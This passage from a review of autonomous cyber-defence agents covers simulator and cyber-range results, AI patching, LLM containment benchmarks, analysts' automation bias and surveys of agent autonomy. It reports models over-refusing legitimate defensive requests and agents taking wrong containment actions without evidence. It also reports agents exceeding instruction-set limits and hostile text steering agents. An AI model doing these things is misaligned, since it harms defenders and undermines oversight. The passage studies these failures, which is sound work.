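Wolk and colleagues then made a small change to the network, swapping the names and operating systems of two servers, without retraining their six defenders. The defenders lost between 89 and 213 per cent more points than before. Each digit in the input belongs to a particular computer, so the defenders had learned facts about individual machines. After the swap, the decoys they had learned to use no longer suited the servers' operating systems. The simple restoring rule scored about the same as before, but that was still far worse than the most badly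 affected defender, which lost 184 points.

Wolk and colleagues think such a mismatch is unlikely in practice, because an owner usually knows what runs on each machine. An owner is more likely to overlook some of the routes an attacker could take. When the researchers added routes, five defenders lost between 1 and 43 per cent more, and one improved slightly. They also tried a clumsier attacker that wasted turns on computers it already controlled. Untrained defenders did better against it, but five of the six trained ones did worse, probably because its path was less predictable than those they had trained against.

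### What a score measures

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the fourth CAGE challenge in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers use as reference points, and got close to the published scores for both. They then looked at where the points came from.

Restoring a computer takes five turns in this simulator. If an agent receives a new order while still busy, the simulator discards the order without an error message, but still deducts a point if the order was a restoration. KEEP normally checks whether its agents are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check, KEEP lost about 100 more points per game, an increase of roughly half. Almost all of the extra loss came from points deducted for restorations that never happened.

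Chance also affects a defender's score, because the official evaluation fixes the random events in the network but not the randomness in the defender's own choices. Identical copies of a defender differed by up to 14.9 points on the same games, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its training program, the average scores ranged from −317 to −190. A published score therefore describes one trained copy, and another copy trained the same way may score much worse. Scores also depend on the attacker, and one that concentrated on causing damage raised both defenders' losses about sixfold.

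For the audit, Rice and colleagues also wrote a supervisor program that knew which computers the attacker controlled and ordered the agents to restore them. When it sent orders immediately, KEEP's agents carried out 60.5 per cent and H-MARL's 35.8 per cent. When it waited until an agent was free, both figures rose to about 99 per cent. A person who gave an order and saw no error would probably assume that the agent had obeyed. The supervisor was a script with perfect information, however, and other simulators may handle orders differently.

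Rice and colleagues know of no defensive agent in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Almost all the evidence for such agents comes from simulators and small test networks.

### From simulation to real software

CSET requires agents to be transferable before deployment, meaning that they must work in networks that don't exactly match their training environment. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 25 experts on why this is hard and divides the problem in two. First, the simulated computers, users and attackers may behave differently from real ones. Second, even with a perfect copy of the network, somebody must translate it into the observations, actions and rewards that the agent learns from.

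This translation can go wrong in simple ways. A simulator pauses while the agent takes its turn, but a real network runs hundreds of processes at once, and messages may arrive late or out of order. An agent might disconnect a server in response to an attack that ended before the alert arrived. If the simulated users are unrealistic, an agent that never encounters normal work during training may learn to defend the network in ways that disrupt that work. Hicks and colleagues believe that these design choices limit progress in the field more than the learning algorithms do. Their view is expert judgement from a workshop, but the results on altered networks are consistent with it.

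Training on a real network would avoid the mismatch, but the agent learns by making mistakes, and those mistakes would affect the organisation. A copy made of virtual machines is safer but very slow. Wolk and colleagues cite an experiment in which one game took 20 to 30 minutes, so a million games, one after another, would take at least 38 years. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) tries to reduce this time by letting the agent learn mostly from imagined sequences of events, and uses the copied network mainly to collect data. The paper calls that copy an "operational network", but no real employees or criminals use it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists as an open problem whether trained defenders remain reliable when the monitoring data, the gaps in detection or the attackers change.

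*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defensive agents in a more realistic setting than the CAGE games. The agents were trained in a simulator and then moved to a network of 37 virtual machines with real operating systems, automated users and an automated attacker. Over 134 two-hour episodes, they could shut a machine down or block its traffic to the rest of the network. The scoring penalized them for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine they put out of use. Five people experienced in log analysis did the same job through a simple web form.

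The attacker either took a direct route to a payroll machine or explored more widely. These are the average costs when the automated users were at work, with the part that the defender's own actions caused in brackets:

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 (0) | 10,875 (0) |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 (8,046) | 12,157 (10,107) |
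| Learned defender | 13,205 (11,770) | 14,270 (12,456) |
| Learned defender, trained with false and missed alerts | 5,812 (4,157) | 8,597 (5,565) |
| People | 2,956 (815) | 2,875 (1,069) |

The automated defenders caused most of the damage counted against them. The first learned defender limited the direct attacker's damage to 1,435, compared with 2,141 for human defenders, but its own actions did more than eight times as much damage as the attacker. Against the direct attacker, doing nothing worked better than every automated defender and about as well as the human defenders. Against the exploring attacker, only the defender trained with unreliable alerts did better than doing nothing.

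The ranking depends on how much an outage costs, as the decision rule in the theory section predicts. Nyberg and colleagues placed a high value on availability in their network, and they calculate that attacks would have to cost about 30 per cent more before any of their agents was worth using against the direct attacker. The human results come from only three people against the direct attacker and two against the exploring one, but they suggest that people were better than the agents at recognising false alarms. Nyberg and colleagues also identify this as the agents' main weakness.

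The results on transfer were more encouraging. These defenders represent the network as relations between types of machine, so they don't need a fixed group of digits for each computer. Removing some machines at random made no significant difference to their performance. The change was mild, since only three machines were candidates for removal and none was on the direct attacker's route, but the test addresses the specific weakness that Wolk and colleagues found.

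### Repairing software

A machine-written patch can fail by leaving the flaw in place or by removing something that the program's users need. DARPA tested for both failures in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, the task was to use language models to help find and patch flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. Seven teams reached the final. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that they could not intervene once they had submitted their systems, even if one got stuck.

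The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 of them (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA's results page gives higher figures of 86 per cent found and 68 per cent patched, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the 2024 semi-final. DARPA doesn't explain the difference, but the same counts out of 63 flaws would give 86 and 68 per cent, so the higher figures may leave out seven flaws.

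These figures combine the work of seven systems, and a buyer would normally have one. DARPA advertises a cost of about $152 per successful task, but its successes include bug reports as well as patches. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That cost per flaw is high partly because seven systems were working on the same flaws.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C. They supplied patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. According to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, the maintainers of one C program found and fixed its flaw at about the same time.

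A system can check its own patch by rerunning the input that triggered the flaw and then running the program's existing tests. *PatchIsland* calls a patch that passes both checks "plausible". Such a patch can still be wrong. For example, if a malicious image file crashes a program, a patch that rejects all images of that format stops the crash and passes the tests if none of them opens such an image. The organisers therefore inspected patches by hand after the final.

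*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, shows how much this inspection mattered. The patches the system submitted for 42 flaws had all passed every automatic check, so an organisation that relied on those checks alone would have installed them all. The organisers accepted 31 and gave no credit for the rest. They did not publish the details of their inspection, so the team does not know which patches failed or why.

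ATLANTIS contained several patching agents, and the best of them produced plausible patches for 29 flaws, compared with 42 for the whole group. This is some evidence that different agents can patch flaws that others miss. Combining agents works well for patches because tests can identify a successful attempt among several failures. Containment has no equivalent test, since nobody can try disconnecting a live server and keep it disconnected only if the alarm turns out to be real.

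### Language models that investigate and contain

*SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 language models a copy of the disk from each of ten compromised cloud computers, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The models had to report what the intruder had done, identify other weaknesses and plan the repairs. They reliably explained the problems that the alerts pointed to, but were much worse at searching the disk for intrusions that had triggered no alert, and at writing and checking complete repair plans. No model found and fixed everything on any of the computers. That standard is demanding, but a single missed back door leaves a computer open to the intruder. Without a human comparison, it is hard to say how far the models fell short of a good analyst.

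Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable result in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*. They entered an agent in an industrial security competition with more than 1,000 teams. It solved 32 of the 34 puzzles, led for about an hour and finished sixth, although its developers paused it halfway through the 48 hours. They conclude that such an agent can match or exceed expert teams in the early phase of incident response. The contest doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the tasks were puzzles such as analysing recorded network traffic or a suspicious program, people fetched the tasks and gave occasional hints, and the agent never had to decide whether to switch anything off. The developers also sell the system.

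*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models on 40 simulated incidents each. In each incident, an attacker sent a deceptive email, used a stolen password, moved to other computers and tried to take data. The model could search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. Its score depended on its actions, not on how well it described the incident.

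| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Wrong share among incidents where it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

When they acted, all four models identified the real threat, but they also took containment actions against unrelated targets. They took most of their actions without first fetching reliable evidence about the target. GPT-5.2 typically acted at the fourth of 15 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh. Barnes concludes that the models lack restraint and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has more of it than the others. The last column, which is derived from the other two, makes this difference look smaller, because when Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted, it made a wrong move about as often as Gemini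 3 or DeepSeek 3.2. Its lower overall error rate came mostly from not acting on more than a third of the attacks.

These rates are not estimates of how often a deployed agent would shut down something important. Every incident contained a real attack, so the test doesn't show how the models respond when there is none. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. There was no human baseline, and developers have since released stronger models. However, all four models could already identify the attacks, so greater skill at that would not help much here. Barnes also confirmed that hostile text can steer an agent that reads it.

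### Refusing too much and going too far

An agent can also fail because its language model refuses a request. Developers train models to refuse requests that would help a criminal, and defenders often ask about the same things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computers against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. The rate was 43.8 per cent for system hardening (changing settings to make a computer harder to attack), 34.3 per cent for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

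Models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. Models also refused more often when users claimed authority by mentioning the competition or their defensive role, rejecting 21.8 per cent of these requests and 11.6 per cent of others. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the requests to remove the claim of authority, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. They suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick, because attackers make them too.

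The reported refusal rates are probably too high, because Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method classed 50 per cent as refusals, whereas human readers classed 35 per cent as refusals. The models date from 2024, but refusals were still a problem in 2026, when Hugging Face's responders met them during a real incident. Some refusals are also easier to defend than the word "bias" implies. For example, one student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, and the model could not verify who was asking.

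Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals matter more for agents than for people. A student who meets a refusal can rephrase the question, try another model or do the work by hand, but an agent may carry on without the answer. In the wholesaler's case, it might disconnect the server, fail to get an analysis of the unfamiliar program, and report the incident as closed with the program still there. The study tested single questions from people, so it did not test this claim about agents. An agent's designer could make it retry or call a person after a refusal, but would have to anticipate the failure, as with the simulator that discards orders without reporting an error.

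An agent might also do more than its task allows. The CAGE games, Nyberg and colleagues' test and Barnes's simulation were unlikely to reveal this, because each gave the defender a fixed set of actions. A language-model agent with wider access may cross a boundary that is set only in its instructions, so permissions it cannot change are a safer way to enforce Kott's rule against destructive actions on other computers.

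### From one agent to ten thousand

None of these tests ran long enough to detect a rare disaster. The agents imagined in the theory section each had a 1-in-10,000 chance per day of wrongly shutting down their organisation. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent's risk is no higher than that, a tester would need about 30,000 days without a wrongful shutdown, or 82 years on one test network. Nyberg and colleagues' 134 episodes total about 11 days. A tester could run a hundred networks at once and finish in ten months, but if they all use the same software and the same simulated staff, an unusual event that would trigger a wrongful shutdown may be missing from every one.

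Averages also don't show whether agents fail together. Barnes tested four models on 40 incidents each and reported how often each model made a wrong containment. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong together in about five or six of the 40 incidents, but the published rates are equally consistent with none or with 18. Nyberg and colleagues' agents always respond to the same input in the same way, so if 10,000 organisations used copies of one of them and received the same misleading alert on similar networks, they should all expect the same mistake.

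Each test also had only one organisation to defend, so no agent could mistake another company's agent for an attacker, and the tests can't show whether wrong blocks would multiply. Nyberg and colleagues penalised the defender for every machine it shut down, but not for any loss to customers or suppliers. The attackers were scripts, so one that discovered how to trigger a needless disconnection would not go on to try it on thousands of other organisations, as a criminal would.

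Researchers could measure some of this without studying 10,000 organisations. They could give every security agent on the market the same few hundred harmless but odd events, such as a backup that has moved to a new provider, and publish which agents acted on which events. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with exam questions.

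## Studies of the people who supervise automation

Most tests of defensive agents leave out the usual safeguard, a person who can overrule the agent. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, for example, people did the agents' job instead of checking it. A supervisor is only useful if they notice the agent's mistakes, which takes time and practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation can make an operator's job harder. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they understand, which leaves the operator with the hardest cases and the job of watching the automation. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they still count on those people when the automation fails.

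To take over, an operator has to understand how the plant behaves, which people learn by running it and forget when they stop. The operator also has to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who responds to an alarm has to act without that preparation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

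Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments from around 1950 to claim that people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. In the best known of these experiments, people watched a dial for two hours and reported occasional double jumps of its hand. The share they missed rose by about ten percentage points after the first half hour and then changed little. The decline is real, but it doesn't justify Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible". An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

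A supervisor also can't follow a computer that decides faster than people and weighs more information. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Kott reached a similar conclusion about network defence. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A plant that can shut down easily and cheaply should do so automatically, but shutting down a payments server that thousands of shops depend on is expensive.

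Bainbridge argues from industrial experience, with few measurements. Security teams also differ from plant operators because they see alerts all day, and Bainbridge accepts that frequent alarms keep people in practice. Loss of skill should therefore become a bigger problem as agents improve and leave people less to do. Bainbridge thinks the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

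### What analysts do with an agent's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on security analysts. Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's own agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious.

In the trial, 167 outside analysts each classified 25 real emails as malicious or harmless, and their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy. Fifty-two worked without the agent, and 56 saw its verdict and a short explanation. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with the suspicious ones first, but did not know an agent was involved. The agent had classified every email correctly, so Bono reversed some verdicts and gave them plausible explanations. Each queue had one malicious email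 marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious.

| Email and verdict | What the analyst did | Saw the verdict | Worked without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

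The agent's wrong reassurances more than doubled the share of attacks that analysts missed. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the 29-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, but chance is unlikely to explain it.

Trusting the agent was still fairly sensible, because the analysts knew that its "harmless" verdicts were right about 95 per cent of the time. In a typical queue, seeing the verdicts helped an analyst clear about four more harmless emails and caused about 0.3 more missed attacks. This trust therefore helps unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. In the theory section's example, an attack cost $490,000 and a needless disconnection $10,000, a ratio of 49, so the same trust would do more harm than good.

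For containment, the wrongly flagged emails matter more, because a similar mistake would disconnect the wholesaler's server. Analysts accepted about half of these false alarms whether or not they saw the verdict. This suggests the emails were hard to judge, though Bono had only five. Suppose the agent flags 100 emails, 80 of them correctly, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. At the rates in the table, analysts who review them would stop about nine of the 20 false alarms but release about ten of the 80 real attacks. If a missed attack is more harmful than a false alarm, the review does more harm than good.

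A supervisor inside the organisation might do better, because they know things that Bono's outside analysts didn't. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One manager had a real version of the wholesaler's problem, in which a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious because it had no information that they were scheduled.

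Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono defends this because analysts mostly agree with such verdicts, but analysts who saw the verdicts still caught 54 per cent of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, and those working without the agent caught 83 per cent. If 118 of 1,000 reported emails were attacks, an agent that caught 80 per cent of them would leave about 24 among the roughly 880 emails it cleared. Analysts took about two minutes per email (the paper labels the times as seconds, but its totals only fit minutes), so checking the cleared emails would take about 29 hours. Analysts who saw the verdicts would find about 13 of the attacks and raise 120 false alarms, while those who didn't would find about 20 and raise 300. Spending two hours per attack found may be reasonable where one stolen password can give access to the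 whole network.

Analysts were more independent in a live security operations centre. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) compares an agent's draft reports on 108 alerts with the reports that six experienced analysts filed. The agent could look things up but not change anything. The analysts kept at least part of its text in 91 per cent of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommendation in 69 per cent.

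However, the only change the analysts made to the agent's recommendations was to cancel proposed actions. They left its recommendation unchanged in all 38 cases where it called an alert harmless. This fits Bono's finding that analysts question an agent more when it raises an alarm than when it calls an alert harmless. The agent may also have been right in those 38 cases, but nobody independently checked its verdicts. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent.

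Evidence from other fields applies to security only by analogy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The review covered aviation, medicine and the military, and found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to attend to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

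People can also trust automation too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public on an identification task. Participants switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of cases in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. In both samples, they rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. They had to answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them harder to mislead.

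### Minutes per decision

If an agent needs approval for 1,000 actions a day and each review takes five minutes, the reviews add up to about 83 hours of work a day, more than ten analysts can do in eight-hour shifts without a break. Eleven analysts could just manage it, but they would be busy 95 per cent of the time. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about seven minutes before anyone opens a request. Thirteen analysts would cut that wait to under a minute. A team needs spare capacity to approve requests quickly, because an intruder can use the delay.

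If the number of requests grows tenfold, the work takes 833 hours and about 104 analysts. If the team stays at eleven analysts, they have 32 seconds per request.

What the screen shows affects how well a person can judge a request in half a minute. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an AI agent's requests, such as sending a file to an auditor. Each volunteer saw 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers approved 55.0 per cent of the forbidden requests when they saw a plain prompt. They approved 32.5 per cent when they saw the original instructions and a full log, and 24.2 per cent when the same facts were organised around the action's consequence. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Both fuller displays roughly doubled the typical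 decision time, from 16 seconds to between 33 and 39.

The volunteers were not analysts, and office tasks are probably easier to judge than intrusions. Still, if one in a hundred of the 10,000 requests is harmful and the overstretched team matches the best of these results, it will approve 24 harmful actions a day. The real figure could be higher because harmful requests would be much rarer than in Hossain and colleagues' study, where half the requests were forbidden. The team could instead review a tenth of the requests for five minutes each and let the rest through. If it picked them at random, about 90 harmful actions would go ahead without review, so it should pick the actions with the greatest reach.

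Many people turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in one session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. Software that sets permissions from past approvals could then give an agent standing permission to do things that people approved only because they were tired, and colleagues may still blame the person who clicked "approve".

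### Review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined how review changed at a software company as its developers adopted AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

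The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, more than the percentages alone indicate, because there were also 3.1 times as many changes overall. People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before. Fatigue can't explain the whole decline in the share they reviewed, because the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

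The software showed no clear sign of harm. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow a change written with AI. He and his colleagues treat these as coarse measures that miss many defects. A security flaw that nobody has discovered would not affect either measure. Human review may also have been catching less than people assume, in which case the company lost little.

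This evidence applies most directly to agents that patch software, because their patches go through the same kind of review. It applies only by analogy to agents that contain intrusions. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them, so other companies may see a smaller effect. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers also describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

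*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in public AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it, rather than a general drop in care.

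### Loss of skill and the next generation of analysts

A 2025 study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies found some evidence of skill loss. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and about 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. For office work, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood the most but learned the least.

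Evidence about security teams consists mostly of forecasts. Thurner and colleagues interviewed people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. One analyst predicted that the loss of skills would get "exponentially worse over time", until a team could no longer function without its language models, and compared this to people forgetting how to read a map. Participants rated over-reliance as the greatest of the five risks they were shown, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager expected people to skip a review because it was easier, then keep skipping reviews until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. The participants know the work well, but nobody measured their skills before and after they started using the models.

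Bono's trial offers weak evidence that practice matters. Analysts with no more than a year of experience found eight or nine percentage points more of the malicious emails than other analysts did. Bono thinks this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported emails. If so, recent practice mattered more than years in the job, as Bainbridge would predict. But Microsoft's agent takes over the checking of reported emails, which is how analysts get this practice.

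Much of a junior analyst's job is deciding which alerts are real. Participants in Thurner and colleagues' study thought that using a language model for this work was feasible and valuable, but most preferred a model that assists analysts over one that works alone. Sorting alerts is also how juniors learn what normal activity looks like. Several participants thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although others considered the models most useful to juniors. One engineer was pleased that juniors could ask a language model instead of their colleagues, because this left experts more time. But experts who get fewer questions also have fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

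A team would not notice the loss at first, because the analysts who learned without agents would still be there. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, about two thirds of the original team will have left after five years, and their replacements may never have investigated an intrusion alone.

Agents can also help with training. A security chief in the study used a language model to write lessons and tests for new staff, and reported much faster onboarding. Faster onboarding doesn't show whether the new analysts can work when the model is wrong or unavailable. The interviews also can't show whether employers will hire fewer juniors, since everyone interviewed already had a job.

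### What might help

Supporters of agents reply that automation frees experts for harder cases, and Bono's results partly support them. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53 per cent longer on each malicious email but about the same time overall. If they reviewed only the emails the agent flagged, they would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without the agent, or about three times as many under less favourable assumptions. But most of this gain comes from skipping the emails the agent cleared, so it depends on how many attacks the agent misses. Bainbridge's objection also still applies, because people who see only hard cases lose the practice that easier ones give them.

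People also make many mistakes when they work without agents. The analysts in Bono's control group missed about a fifth of the malicious emails, and 58 per cent of the emails they called malicious were harmless. They were not working through the night, so a tired analyst on call might do worse. An agent with the accuracy Bono assumes would miss about as many attacks and raise far fewer false alarms. But in Nyberg and colleagues' containment test, the few people who took part did much better than the agents against an attacker that explored the network. Human review is therefore easier to justify for containment than for sorting emails.

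*Trusting the Tool* summarises research on explanations of AI answers. They increased over-reliance in some experiments, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Bono's false verdicts came with plausible explanations, which may have made them more convincing.

Analysts in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* used an AI agent for only three tickets in the first four weeks, and for 105 after it began to attach screenshots from the services it had consulted. The model worked only with text, so it could not have invented the screenshots, and analysts could check a claim against them at a glance. The increase in use is evidence that analysts found the agent more useful, but not that they caught more of its errors.

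Another remedy is to make analysts decide before they see the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* also lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Deciding first takes up most of the time the agent was supposed to save, so it suits a few important decisions better than 10,000 routine ones.

An organisation can also test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes planting wrong requests among the real ones, using software to block them before they take effect, and checking a sample of past reviews. A team that planted five among each day's 1,000 requests would have 100 results after 20 working days, enough to estimate the share of wrong requests its reviewers miss to within about ten percentage points. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Five in 1,000 may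 be too few to have that effect, but the 2026 paper reports no results.

Bainbridge suggested making up for operators' lost practice by letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by training them on simulators. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted the training to teach general problem-solving strategies.

A security team could train its juniors and audit the agent at the same time by having the juniors assess a random 50 of each day's 1,000 alerts without seeing the agent's answers. At five minutes per alert, this takes about four hours a day. If the juniors' answers are reliable and reveal no mistakes by the agent after six days (300 alerts), the team can be 95 per cent confident that the agent is wrong less than about 1 per cent of the time. However, any particular mistake has only a 5 per cent chance of being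 in the sample.

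## Observation and surveys of systems in use

A reviewer can prevent an agent's mistake only if the agent waits for the review. Surveys from 2026 suggest that agents still wait in most security operations centres. The share of respondents who say their organisation lets AI or other automated tools act alone ranges from about a twentieth to about a third, depending on the action and the wording of the question. Companies that sell security software paid for most of these surveys, and all the surveys rely on what people say about their organisations, which may differ from what the software does.

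### Owning a tool and letting it act

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is useful because it covers both whether organisations use AI security tools and how much they let those tools do. An organisation can own a tool and ignore its advice, or take its advice without letting it change anything. In October and November 2025, Darktrace, which sells AI that detects and stops attacks, and a research firm surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries. Of these, 67 per cent said their organisation used agentic AI for security. Only 14 per cent said the AI in their security operations centre could act independently, including some repairs. Another 70 per cent said it could act with human approval, and 13 per cent said it only made recommendations. So at most about a fifth of those using agentic AI let it act alone.

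Eighteen per cent of chief information security officers said their AI could act independently, compared with 9 per cent of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate what their organisations have deployed. But the two groups may work at different organisations, and executives may know about automatic settings that analysts rarely see. The analysts' figure probably comes from about 11 people.

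*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst. Forty per cent had AI running in their security operations centre. Among those users, 13 per cent limited it to reading and sorting alerts, and 44 per cent let it recommend actions for a person to carry out. Another 30 per cent let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, and 13 per cent extended this to medium-risk actions. Nobody gave it full autonomy. In total, 43 per cent of users, or about 17 per cent of all respondents, let the AI act without approval. This is close to Darktrace's 14 per cent, although the questions were different.

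A survey for Kai, another supplier, produced a higher figure. SecurityInfoWatch (2026) reports that 32 per cent of 500 chief information security officers, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, permitted automated remediation, which here means repairing known flaws. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) describes the same 32 per cent as allowing remediation "without human approval". These descriptions differ, because software can install a patch automatically after a person has approved it. The survey also questioned only executives, the group that reported the most autonomy in Darktrace's survey.

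The lowest figure comes from *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a report from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Seven per cent of AI users called their deployment "fully autonomous", meaning the AI operated with very little oversight. An organisation that lets an agent isolate laptops but nothing else would probably not choose that description. Bromiley works at Prophet Security, and another supplier, Backslash, sponsored the report.

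| Survey | Who answered | Uses AI for security | Lets software act alone | On what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | 1,540 people at organisations with at least 500 staff | 67% (agentic AI) | 14% | Some repairs and other actions |
| Kohgadai | 250 security leaders and practitioners | 40% | About 17% | Low-risk actions, sometimes medium-risk |
| SecurityInfoWatch, on Kai's survey | 500 security chiefs at large companies | – | 32% | Repairing known flaws |
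| Bromiley | 536 people whose organisations use or plan to use AI | 78% | About 5% | Unspecified |

Figures for ownership vary even more. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79 per cent of 444 security operations staff used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent had made them part of a defined workflow. Most of the rest used them informally, so an analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a log entry may count as a user. CIO Dive reports that 62 per cent of organisations in a survey of 649 North American practitioners had adopted some form of AI. *State of Exposure Management report reveals gap* (CIO Influence, 2026) reports that 88 per cent of 300 US security leaders surveyed by the supplier Seemplicity (2026) had AI in their security tools, but only 31 per cent fully trusted its recommendations when deciding which problems to fix first.

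Autonomy can look much more common when a survey asks a broader question. In Snyk's *The End of Human Speed Security*, half of security leaders said that AI already took actions without direct human review. They were describing AI across the whole company, including software development, and Snyk concedes that some of this autonomy is "perceived".

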